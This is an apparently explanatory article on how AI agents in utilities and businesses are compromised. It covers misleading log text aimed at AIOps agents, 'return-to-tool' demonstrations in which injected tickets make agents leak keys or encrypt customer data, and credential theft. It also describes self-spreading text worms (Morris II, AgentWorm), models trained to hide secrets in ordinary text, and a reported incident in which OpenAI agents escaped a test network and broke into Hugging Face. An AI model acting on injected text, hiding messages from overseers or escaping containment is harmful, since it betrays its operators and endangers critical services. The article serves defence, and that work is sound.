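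Mistakes in the company's records also weakened the safeguard. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the three conductors that carry the current), the safeguard approved 12% of unsafe requests. The same records list each smart meter's phase, so the meters were not fully independent of the mistake.

Xia then put Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in the agent's role and gave them a tool for reading the smart meters. The models usually used it without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved all 174 requests.

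The false readings alone did no damage when the agents could consult another source, but some agents failed to use that source properly when the request came with a one-sentence note that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The independent safeguard, which ran outside the agent and ignored the note, would have blocked all three approvals. These are small numbers from one simulated network and one family of models, and the attacker didn't adapt to the agents' checks.

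### False measurements in mobile networks

Open RAN mobile networks combine parts from different suppliers and use software to adjust the radio equipment based on its performance measurements. The survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes attackers who insert false performance reports or use large numbers of compromised phones to send misleading ones. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which falsifying only part of the data disrupted several network functions. It proposes screening the reports for anomalies before most of the control software uses them. Functions that can't wait for the screening would still read the raw data and remain exposed.

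Most of this control software takes in only numbers. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) favours giving the job to language-model agents, but concedes that they would also read text from system logs and from customers' devices. An attacker could then send commands to the network as well as false figures.

### Logs that strangers can write to

Companies already use agents to diagnose and repair their software, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents rely on telemetry, the logs and measurements that running software produces. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider with no account could mislead these agents. The attack works in four steps.

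1. The attacker sends a website requests that cause errors.
2. The website's software logs the errors, along with text from the requests. That text gives a false explanation of the errors and recommends a repair that would make the system less secure.
3. The number of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs, accepts the explanation and proposes or carries out the repair.

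The researchers ran two kinds of agent, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. They tried to get the agents to make three harmful repairs, such as reverting a program to a version with known security flaws, and repeated every combination five times, for 180 trials. In about 90% of trials, the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another language model judged the matches, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

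The models tested are now old, and GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o, so the attack success rate may be lower for current models. The rate also depended on how much free text the attacker could get into the telemetry. The hardest site to attack was the hotel site, which recorded only the web addresses visitors requested, in a format that garbled the attacker's text.

Ordinary prompt injection failed completely in the same setting. The researchers tried ten standard commands, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, three times each, and the agent usually recognised them as malicious or ignored them. The successful text looked like a colleague's diagnosis, which is largely why detection products missed it too. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of it, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught 15%.

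Human approval may also be less reliable here than it sounds. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added accurate details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software, and a person who checked those details would find them correct.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, treats everything a visitor can write as untrusted. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input of the application and records which log fields it appears in. AIOpsShield then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels before the agent reads them. The same visitor name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. People can still read the original logs.

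AIOpsShield stopped every attack in the tests and had little effect on the agent's success when there was no attack. On 12 repair tasks without an attack, each run three times, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it. But AIOpsShield can miss a field that the defender failed to find or a log entry with no regular structure, and it can't protect the agent if the attacker controls another of the agent's sources. It also doesn't change the error count, because those errors really happened, so the agent still has to work out that someone caused them on purpose.

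### Matching the defence to the falsehood

Removing visitors' text works for repairs because the agent rarely needs it, but a security team's agent does. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines language models that sort security alerts. The attacker chooses the attempted usernames, email headers and web addresses that end up in the logs, and if the defender hides those fields, the agent loses evidence of the attack it is supposed to investigate. One defence the study tests is limiting the model's output to a fixed set of answers. This would keep a hidden command from making the agent do something unrelated, but the agent could still label an attack harmless.

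None of this helps when the false data contains no text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. If an attacker falsely reports failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one, the agent starts recommending it. The defender can compare the events that programs sent with the events the database received, check whether one source supplies most of the bad results, and look for unauthorised changes to the definition of success.

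For T7, the simplest defence is a physical plausibility check. If the temperature reading for a heavily loaded transformer matches the surrounding air, the sensor is probably broken or the reading false. This check catches faults and careless attackers, but it would miss an intruder who substitutes readings from a healthy transformer under a similar load.

Customers' smart meters are a better check, as long as their readings reach the distributor by a route the intruder doesn't control. If homes on the rural line show unstable voltage while T7's own record looks normal, the harness can keep the priority unchanged and send the case to a dispatcher. Reading the meters on request takes minutes, which is fast enough for a work order. The distributor also has to protect the record of which homes T7 supplies. If the planner's account can edit that record, the intruder can make the agent check homes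 supplied by a different transformer.

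## How a compromised agent differs from conventional malware

Suppose T7 fails in January, months after the agent gave its repair a low priority, and the distributor hires investigators. They scan the agent's server for malicious programs and find none, because the intruder only added a sentence to the maintenance notes. In the logs, they see the agent's account opening a ticket, as it does every day. If the distributor reinstalls the agent, the new copy will read the same note.

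Malware, which is software written to do harm, usually leaves investigators more evidence than a compromised agent does. The table compares typical cases, and both columns have exceptions.

| | Conventional malware | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign material | A program, a script or an altered file | Often just text or numbers in a place that normally holds them; sometimes altered model weights |
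| Authority used | That of the infected account, sometimes extended by exploiting a software flaw | The agent's own permissions |
| What the logs show | Often a new process, file or network connection | The agent's usual account using its usual tools |
| After a reinstall | Usually gone, unless it also hid somewhere else | Still active if the altered data sits outside the reinstalled software |
| Adaptation | Follows its code or waits for a person's commands | Can choose its steps to suit what it finds |
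| Reliability | Runs in much the same way each time on the same system | Varies with the model, the wording and sometimes from one run to the next |
| Reconstruction | Analysts can take the program apart and run it again | Investigators need the text the model read, and a second run may turn out differently |

Malware can survive a reinstall too, for example in a computer's firmware, but its author has to build in that ability. Poisoned memory survives because the harness is designed to keep the agent's memory.

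Attackers also hide ordinary malware in AI products. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of them ran hidden code when a user loaded it and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The harmful part of the file was a conventional program. According to Matsuoka, such code is easier to find than a rule hidden in a model's weights, and easier for an attacker to make reliable.

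The best real example of adaptation involves agents that nobody had compromised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their test network and broke into Hugging Face. In Matsuoka's account, when one channel for commands or data failed, they switched to another, and no person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, so investigators can trace even a long series of agent actions if the affected systems keep good logs. Those agents had to exploit flaws to get in, which the distributor's agent would not need to do because it is already inside.

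### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In an example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company loses money through its procurement agent even though every security check returns the correct result. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The company had given the agent broad access to avoid delays and had reviewed its permissions only when it first went into service. Other agents had also come to trust its actions, and the attack triggers no alert.

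Suppose the compromised tool looks up delivery dates. Along with a date, it returns a statement that a supplier has changed its bank details. The agent updates the contract and approves a payment of £40,000. The finance system confirms that the request comes from the agent's account and that the account may approve payments of that size, but it has no information about why the agent approved the payment.

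The audit record then accurately lists the agent's name, the time, the supplier and the amount, just as it would for a genuine payment. To tell the fraudulent payment from a genuine one, an investigator needs the delivery tool's reply, which the finance system never received and only the harness could have saved.

The company labeled the date-lookup tool "low-risk" and didn't guard it closely because the tool can do little harm by itself. But the agent that reads the tool's replies can also approve payments. The company should have rated the tool by what the agent could do after reading a false reply.

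ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar problem in a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the start-up decisions and can use account functions that should require a new check for each request, so both the request and the permission are wrong.

Logs become harder to interpret when several agents share a job. In another of the agencies' examples, planning, retrieval and execution agents work together to approve payments, and one payment is wrong. Each agent has only a partial log, so investigators struggle to identify which agent caused the error. The agencies add that agents' logs can be very long, repetitive and loosely structured. Even a company that keeps every log can therefore have trouble finding the tool reply that explains the payment.

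### Attacks that used only approved tools

The procurement agent is hypothetical, but researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, have built working systems with the same weakness. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which hidden instructions cause an agent to use its authorised tools against the people it works for. The name refers to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker chains together pieces of a program's own code instead of injecting new code.

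TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes three demonstrations. In the first, an agent answered support tickets by posting comments on them. The database that stored the tickets also held secret keys, which the agent's account could read. The connector, the software that passed the agent's queries to the database, was supposed to stop the agent from changing the database but had a known flaw. The researchers filed a ticket with hidden instructions. In two tool calls, the agent read the keys and posted them as a comment on the ticket, where the person who had filed it could read them.

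That connector was a real product with more than 100,000 downloads. Another security company, Datadog, disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but the flawed version remained on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, until TrendAI reported it in January 2026 and Docker removed it.

The second demonstration involved an agent that prioritized support tickets, much like the distributor's agent. After reading a malicious ticket, it encrypted every customer's email address with the database's encryption function, then set the ticket's priority as usual. On a live system, this would have prevented customers from logging in by email or resetting their passwords. An attacker could demand money for the passphrase without installing ransomware. The researchers repeated the attack with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Those models are now old, so the result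 doesn't establish how current ones would respond.

In the third, an agent copied details from customers' passports into a database. Customers could upload a passport and view only their own record, but the agent could read and change the whole database. Hidden text in a passport image led the agent to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which the website then displayed for the attacker to confirm.

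TrendAI sells products that protect AI systems, and some of its conclusions go beyond what its tests showed. The first attack broke a rule that the database was read-only, through a flaw that should have been patched, yet TrendAI writes that the attacks violated no policies. Park also argues that role-based permissions don't help because they control which tables an agent can touch but not which rows. But PostgreSQL, the database in the first two demonstrations, can restrict access to both rows and columns. If the priority-setting agent had been able to change only the priority column, it could not have encrypted anyone's address.

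The demonstrations also left more evidence than the description of undetectable attacks suggests. In the encryption test, the harness's record of tool calls contained the agent's commands. TrendAI suggests that investigators could recover the passphrase from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which the database uses to recover from crashes. This is doubtful because the log records changes to the data, not the text of commands. The log is more useful for restoring a backup to the moment before the attack, if the company has kept it long enough. TrendAI warns that on a busy database without an archive, older parts of the log may disappear within minutes or hours.

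Even with these reservations, all three demonstrations support the comparison in the table. The attacker supplied a document or a ticket, and the company's own software carried out the rest of the attack, so a malware scanner would have had no malicious program to find.

### Stealing an agent's credentials

In two well-documented incidents involving AI agents, the attackers stole the agents' access but did not alter their decisions. In the first, they took access tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent that the software company Salesloft provides for other companies' websites. The tokens let Drift read its customers' records in Salesforce, a service many companies use to store customer and support data.

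Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's summary of how the theft began. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had not explained at the time of that summary how the attackers got into the GitHub account, so it is unknown whether phishing was involved.

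*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports from Google's investigation that the attackers used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

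One of the victims, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August, they logged in from a new internet address at 11:11:23 and started a bulk export 33 seconds later. They copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. At 11:15:42, they deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

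The attacker had a valid credential, but the logs contained unfamiliar internet addresses and the names of the attacker's software, including a tool that searches for secrets. The distributor's logs would contain no such clues about T7, because the agent ran from its usual server. But such clues don't guarantee early detection. Cloudflare learned of the breach only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the export.

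Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, which cut off that route into Salesforce. Replacing the tokens would not have been enough if the attackers had also altered the agent's data.

The second incident began at Context.ai, which offered an office product whose agents could act in users' other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). In March 2026, Context.ai stopped an intruder in its cloud environment. In April, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's email and document service, Google Workspace.

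According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker decrypted and stole environment variables that some customers had not marked as sensitive. These variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel checked its published software packages with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no evidence of tampering. Trend Micro lists as unverified a claim that someone offered Vercel data for sale on a criminal forum.

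Neither Context.ai nor Vercel reported that anyone had altered an agent's instructions, memory or model. The agents mattered because users had given them broad access to other services, and the tokens for that access were stored together. An attacker who stole the tokens could reach those services without manipulating the agents.

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners also treats the theft of an agent's keys as a separate risk. The agencies point out that a thief who uses an agent's identity bypasses the limits on the agent's behaviour. Someone who tries to mislead the agent has to get past those limits because the model may refuse, but a thief with a stolen token can act without going through the model.

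Credential theft can lead to a compromised agent if the thief edits data that the agent later reads. A company that has lost a token with write access therefore needs to check what the thief changed as well as what they copied.

### Five conditions for a leak

A compromised agent can leak a secret only if five conditions hold at once. Matsuoka writes the requirement as:

$$\text{leak} = S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R$$

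The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". $S$ is access to a secret, $T$ is an activated trigger, $A$ is authority to propose or carry out an action, $E$ is an outgoing channel, and $R$ is a receiver who can collect or decode the result. If any of these is missing, the leak fails. TrendAI's first demonstration had all five.

| Condition | How the demonstration met it | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
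| Access to a secret | The agent's account could read the stored keys | Denying the account access to those keys |
| Activated trigger | The agent read the malicious ticket | Hard to remove, since reading tickets was the agent's job |
| Authority to act | The agent could query the database and, because of the flaw, write to it | Fixing the flaw |
| Outgoing channel | The agent posted the keys in the ticket's comments | Checking comments for keys before customers could see them |
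| Receiver | The attacker could open their own ticket | Hard to remove, since anyone could file a ticket |

The cheapest fix was probably the first one, because an agent that answers support tickets has no need to read other people's keys.

Cutting the agent off from the internet would not have closed the outgoing channel here, because the keys travelled through the company's own support system. Ordinary prose can also serve as a channel. Matsuoka describes an experiment, TrojanStego, in which researchers trained models to hide a 32-bit secret in normal-looking text. A receiver could recover the secret with 87% accuracy from one text and more than 97% by comparing three. At 8 bits per character, 32 bits is four characters, so a 16-character password would take four messages. This is slow, but people had difficulty telling the altered text from normal text.

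The five conditions apply to leaks, not to sabotage. The false note about T7 required no secret, outgoing channel or receiver. The agent only had to read the note and have authority to open a ticket. Isolating the agent from the internet therefore makes theft much harder but does little to prevent a bad work order at a utility.

### How much of this is new

Security teams could fairly object that they have seen nearly all of this before. An insider uses a valid account and leaves normal-looking records. A logic bomb is code hidden in a system to do damage when a condition is met, such as a certain date, so it can lie dormant as a backdoor does. A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, often has broad permissions that nobody reviews, and an attacker who hijacks the account gains all of them.

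Attackers also routinely use the administration tools already on a network so that they can install fewer programs that scanners might detect. In 2015, intruders cut power in Ukraine using the distribution companies' own control software.

Text that acts as a command is also an old problem. In SQL injection, which is decades old, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Park overlooks such attacks in writing that before AI, an attacker had to run code to make something happen on a system. The flaw in TrendAI's first demonstration was closely related to SQL injection. False data without commands, such as falsified meter readings, could also mislead a control room long before anyone connected a language model to it.

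ASD's ACSC and its partners largely side with this objection. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to protect them within their existing security programmes, using familiar measures such as limited permissions, continuous monitoring and incident response. They also class an attacker who acts through a compromised agent as an insider threat, a category security teams already have. But they add that an agent's autonomy can amplify conventional risks, and that rules written for human staff don't always work for agents.

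The objection holds against most rows of the table. Valid authority, normal-looking logs and the absence of a foreign program all have clear precedents, and a company that handles insiders and service accounts well already has many of the defenses it needs. The objection is weaker against the claim that plain data can redirect a general-purpose decision-maker.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. No equally dependable method is known for language models, which receive instructions and documents as one run of text. Even such a method would not stop the note about T7, because the note is a false statement and not an instruction.

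A conventional program can also act on a false statement, but only in ways its programmers built in. If an older maintenance system had a field for each transformer's installation date, a false date might postpone an inspection. An engineer could read the code and list everything the field affects. A free-text comment would affect nothing, because the program never used comments. The distributor's agent reads the comments and may use any sentence in them to decide which records to search, what priority to set or what to tell a dispatcher, so nobody can write a complete list of which data affects which action.

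A compromised agent is probably most like a deceived employee. A false email can lead an honest accountant to pay a criminal. But the accountant usually can't read control-room data or process hundreds of requests overnight, and a colleague may ask about the payment. An agent can be misled by false information as a person can, but it has the speed and access of a service account.

### Why inconsistency can hurt the attacker

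An attacker can test malware on a copy of the target's system and expect much the same result on the real one, but can't count on that when trying to mislead an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that an agent may act differently when given what appears to be the same prompt, partly because the model's output is somewhat random and partly because the agent's environment changes.

In TrendAI's encryption test, the researchers revised their text six times, with an AI chatbot's help, before it worked reliably. They acknowledge that each failed version could alert a defender. For the passport test, they generated 200 versions of the hidden text and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data at least once. This shows that the weakness is widespread, but getting a model to leak once is much easier than reliably attacking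 a particular company.

The choice of model can also make a large difference to whether an attack works. Matsuoka cites a now-dated US government evaluation that measured how often hidden instructions got agents to attempt harmful actions. DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant trials, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. A company that changes its model for unrelated reasons could therefore disable an attack without knowing it existed, or make itself easier to attack.

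Park argues that inconsistency favours the attacker, who needs only one success. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who files 20 tickets has an 88% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). The argument is good when attempts take little effort and nobody notices the failures, as might be true of a public support form. But the attacker also leaves an average of 18 failed attempts in the ticket system, and any of them could reveal the attack.

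The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs several agents to act together, as the intruders in Ukraine did when they struck three companies at almost the same time. If an attack on an agent works 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 34% chance of working at three companies at once ($0.7^3$) and about a 3% chance at ten. Attacks on agents that use the same model and read the same false document would tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance could be considerably higher. Even so, an attacker who needs precise timing has good reason to prefer conventional malware or stolen credentials.

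Inconsistency makes the investigators' work harder too. If they give the agent the same fault report and it assigns T7 a high priority, they haven't shown that the false note was harmless. They have to run the case many times with the note and many times without it. If the agent chooses low priority in 14 of 20 runs with the note and 2 of 20 without it, the note very probably influenced the decision. They can run this test only if the distributor kept the exact text the model read, the agent's settings and the version of the model it was using.

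## How a compromise can spread through a critical network

If the investigators conclude that the false note misled the maintenance agent, they must also find out how far the error spread. Suppose the distributor also runs three other agents, one that answers customers' outage calls, one that orders spare parts and one that plans the crews' work. None of them reads maintenance notes, but all three depend in some way on the maintenance agent, which does.

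### Routes from one agent to another

| Route | What could happen at the distributor |
|---|---|
| Messages | The maintenance agent tells the crew-planning agent that T7 is new, and the planning agent drops T7's next inspection |
| Shared memory | The parts agent searches the same case records, finds T7 listed as replaced and doesn't order a spare |
| Common extensions | All four agents use one plugin to read the equipment register, so someone who alters the plugin changes what all four read |
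| Delegated tasks | The outage-call agent can't open work orders and asks the maintenance agent to do it, so a caller who deceives the outage-call agent gains the use of the maintenance agent's permissions |
| Reused credentials | Two agents share one service account, so a thief who takes the key from one can reach everything the other can |

The false note spreads only as far as agents happen to repeat it. A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next. Among agents, a worm can be plain text that includes an instruction to pass it on. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the term "prompt infection" for malicious instructions that travel in messages between agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration called AgentHopper, which spread between coding agents through code repositories.

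Shared extensions are a weak point even when nobody has tampered with them. Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). These are flaws that an attacker might exploit, and the share of skills that are malicious is much lower.

Attackers have already used shared software packages to reach agents in real-world use. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised about 323 packages in a public library of JavaScript code in May 2026. It added a command to coding agents' start-up settings so that its credential-stealing program ran again in each new session. It also searched the machine for other code projects and used ordinary code to copy itself into them, so it could spread without manipulating a model.

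### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early text worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. The attacker only needs to send an email. Its text tells the model to prioritize these instructions, copy them into its output and do something harmful, such as adding private details from other emails. The worm then spreads in four steps.

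1. The victim's assistant automatically saves the email in its retrieval store.
2. The victim later asks for help with another message, and the search returns the attacker's email.
3. The model writes a draft that contains the private details and a copy of the instructions.
4. The draft goes out, and the recipient's assistant saves it in turn.

The researchers tested this on real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, using an assistant they had written. About one in five of the emails it generated compromised a new assistant. In a later version of the study, which Matsuoka summarises, the worm passed through a chain of 20 assistants. It still copied itself and leaked data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate with Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. Both models are now old. The private details also went to the next recipient in the chain, who was not necessarily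 the attacker.

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that compares the model's input with its output, because a worm of this kind has to reproduce its own text. The detector caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. It would be less useful against the claim that T7 is new, which one agent can pass to another in entirely different words.

### AgentWorm

Morris II stays in a retrieval store and does nothing until a search returns it. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote a worm that gets into an agent's standing instructions, which load without a search. They tested it on OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active installations and keeps those instructions in text files that the agent can edit. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw also typically runs with all the permissions of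 the person who installed it.

The infected agent and its target share a chat channel. The infected agent presents the worm as a routine set-up step and tries to get the target to add it to its instructions. It can do this with a chat message, a link to a web page or a recommendation to install a skill. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all three of these things happened:

- the text was in the target's instructions afterwards;
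- the harmful task ran when the target restarted;
- the target passed the worm on during an ordinary conversation.

The researchers tested three delivery methods and three harmful tasks on five models, running each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The attacks succeeded in 63% of trials. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and 46% of trials succeeded on the first. Attacks succeeded least often against Kimi-K2.5, at 40%, and most often against MiniMax-M2.5, at 84%. The researchers did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

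Skills were the most effective delivery method, at 82%, compared with 55% for chat messages and 51% for web pages. The worm also spread furthest through skills. In chains limited to five agents, it reached an average of 4.8 agents through skills and 3.0 through chat messages. Each model reworded the chat version slightly, so it became vaguer and less convincing as it spread.

OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, a sealed workspace that discards any changes to files when the session ends. In a separate test of 180 trials on four models, the sandbox prevented every infection. This result doesn't depend on the models' judgement, because the worm's text never reaches the real instruction file. Even the strictest written warnings only reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% on the same four models.

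Restricting the agent to a few harmless commands also reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but only because the harmful task couldn't run. The worm still got into the target's instructions in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%. An agent with few permissions can therefore pass a worm to an agent with more, even if it can't do any damage itself. At the distributor, the outage-call agent could do this, since it can't open a work order but can send messages to an agent that can.

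Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on. Only 14 of the files in their collection came from active deployments, and operators who publish their settings may not be typical. An adapted version of the worm also succeeded on Hermes, a separately developed agent, in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill version on OpenClaw with the same model.

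The researchers also projected how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of agents ended up infected when people cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of contact. The projection depends on assumptions that nobody has measured, including that every agent meets five others per round. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice an odd request.

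### How two groups of agents can sustain an infection

That projection treats all agents as alike, whereas a company's agents differ in what they can reach. Matsuoka works through an example with two classes. Networked agents can send messages or write to shared records. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still read some of what the networked agents produce. He invented all the numbers to illustrate the method:

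$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each number is the average count of new, lasting infections that one carrier causes before someone removes it. A networked carrier (top row) infects 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An isolated carrier (bottom row) infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

Neither class can sustain the infection alone, because each carrier produces less than one new carrier of its own kind. If only networked agents existed, 100 carriers would lead to 75, then 56, then 42. The connection between the classes changes this. A networked carrier infects 0.75 networked agents directly. It also infects 0.40 isolated agents, and each of those starts a chain of about 1.82 isolated carriers, counting itself ($1/(1-0.45)$). Each carrier in the chain then infects 0.55 networked agents:

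$$0.75 + 0.40 \times 1.82 \times 0.55 \approx 1.15$$

Each networked carrier therefore leads to more than one other, and the infection grows. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, $\rho$, gives the growth per round once the proportions of the two classes have settled:

$$\rho = \frac{(0.75+0.45) + \sqrt{(0.75-0.45)^2 + 4 \times 0.40 \times 0.55}}{2} \approx 1.092$$

This is lower than 1.15 because the detour through isolated agents takes extra rounds. At 1.092, the number of new carriers doubles about every eight rounds.

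Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported content, prevents agents from changing their own instructions and removes carriers sooner. The rows become (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12), and the eigenvalue falls to 0.381. Starting from 100 networked carriers, the expected numbers are:

| Round | New networked carriers | New isolated carriers | Total | Total with controls |
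|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 115 | 43 |
| 2 | 78 | 48 | 126 | 17 |
| 3 | 85 | 53 | 138 | 6 |
| 4 | 93 | 58 | 151 | 2 |

If the eigenvalue is above 1, the expected number of new carriers grows in the early stages, and if it is below 1, the infection is expected to die out. A company can get below 1 without cutting every connection. With Matsuoka's first set of numbers, reducing only the isolated-to-networked rate from 0.55 to 0.30 would lower the eigenvalue to 0.98.

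To use this method on a real network, a defender would have to estimate each entry. Matsuoka splits it into five factors:

$$B_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\, \tau_i\, d_{ij}\, s_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how often a carrier contacts agents of the other class (or its own), and $\tau$ is how long it stays active. The other three terms are the probabilities that the message arrives ($d$), that it works ($s$) and that the infection lasts ($p$). For example, one contact a day for ten days, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, gives 0.75. Removing carriers after five days would halve that. Experiments like AgentWorm can help estimate $s$ and $p$, but contact rates and removal times depend on the company.

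The eigenvalue doesn't predict how many days a round takes, how many agents the worm will eventually reach or how much harm they will do. An outbreak above the threshold can still die out by chance if it starts from one carrier, and even below the threshold, a single infection can be serious if it reaches the wrong agent. The calculation also assumes plenty of uninfected agents, but the distributor has only four.

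It also leaves out shared sources. If the intruder alters a repair procedure that all four agents read, all four can go wrong on the same day without infecting one another. For a company with a few agents and one shared document store, that is probably a greater danger than a worm.

### From the office network to the equipment

The distributor's four agents are all on the business network. An intruder who controls their decisions still has to get through several barriers to reach the operational technology (OT) and open a circuit breaker, the switch that interrupts current on a line.

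| Boundary | What a compromised agent would need | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Business network to site-wide OT systems | A connection that accepts incoming traffic, and an account on the other side | Network separation, firewalls, one-way gateways |
| Site-wide systems to control software | An operator's or engineer's credentials | Separate accounts, a second login step, remote access that staff enable only when they need it |
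| Control software to a breaker | Authority to send switching commands, and knowledge of which breaker matters | Human switching procedures |
| An open or closed breaker to damaged equipment | A fault that nothing interrupts, or altered protection settings | Protective relays |

A one-way gateway is hardware that can send data out of the OT network but cannot carry a signal back in. If the distributor installed one, the control room would send a copy of its database to the business side, and the agent would query the copy. The agent now queries the real database through a read-only account. Only software enforces that restriction, and TrendAI's first demonstration showed how a flaw in a connector can defeat a read-only rule.

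Switching procedures protect against human error. Typically, one person writes out the steps, another checks them, and the crew confirms each one. Before touching a line, the crew tests that it is dead and connects it to earth. The voltage detector doesn't rely on the database, so the test protects the crew even if an agent has wrongly told everyone that the line is off. But a written procedure doesn't stop someone who can send commands through the control software, as the intruders in Ukraine did.

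A protective relay measures current or voltage at its own location and trips a breaker when it detects a fault, without waiting for the control room. This limits damage to equipment, but it doesn't stop an intruder from cutting customers' power by opening a breaker on a healthy line, where the relay may detect no fault. Many relays also have settings that engineers can change over a network, so the protection is weaker against someone who has gained access to an engineer's workstation.

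An intruder doesn't get past any of these barriers just by spreading from one office agent to another. Compromising ten agents on the business network gives the intruder no more access to a breaker than compromising one, unless one of the ten has an account on the OT side.

### Harm through bad advice

The barriers in the table stop unauthorised commands, but the false note causes T7 to fail without any such command, by preventing a repair.

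The other agents can then make the failure worse. When T7 fails, a fuse or relay disconnects it and the rural line loses power. The parts agent hasn't ordered a spare because the case records list T7 as new, and the planning agent has sent the nearest crew elsewhere. An outage that might have been short could last for days, even though no agent accessed the control software.

Bad advice can also cause several failures at once. Operators usually plan high-voltage networks to survive the loss of any one major component, which works best when failures are independent. An altered maintenance procedure could delay repairs to many components at the same time. Agents that review requests to take equipment out of service, like those at California's grid operator, could have a more immediate effect. If a false procedure led them to recommend two outages that should never overlap, the human reviewers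 or a separate network study would have to catch the conflict.

The attacker still can't choose when T7 fails, but the method could suit someone who wants to weaken a utility slowly and make the failures look like bad luck.

### What OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test, which it was running with some safeguards disabled. Nobody had used phishing to reach the agents, or poisoned them by altering their training data, memory or instructions to turn them against their operator.

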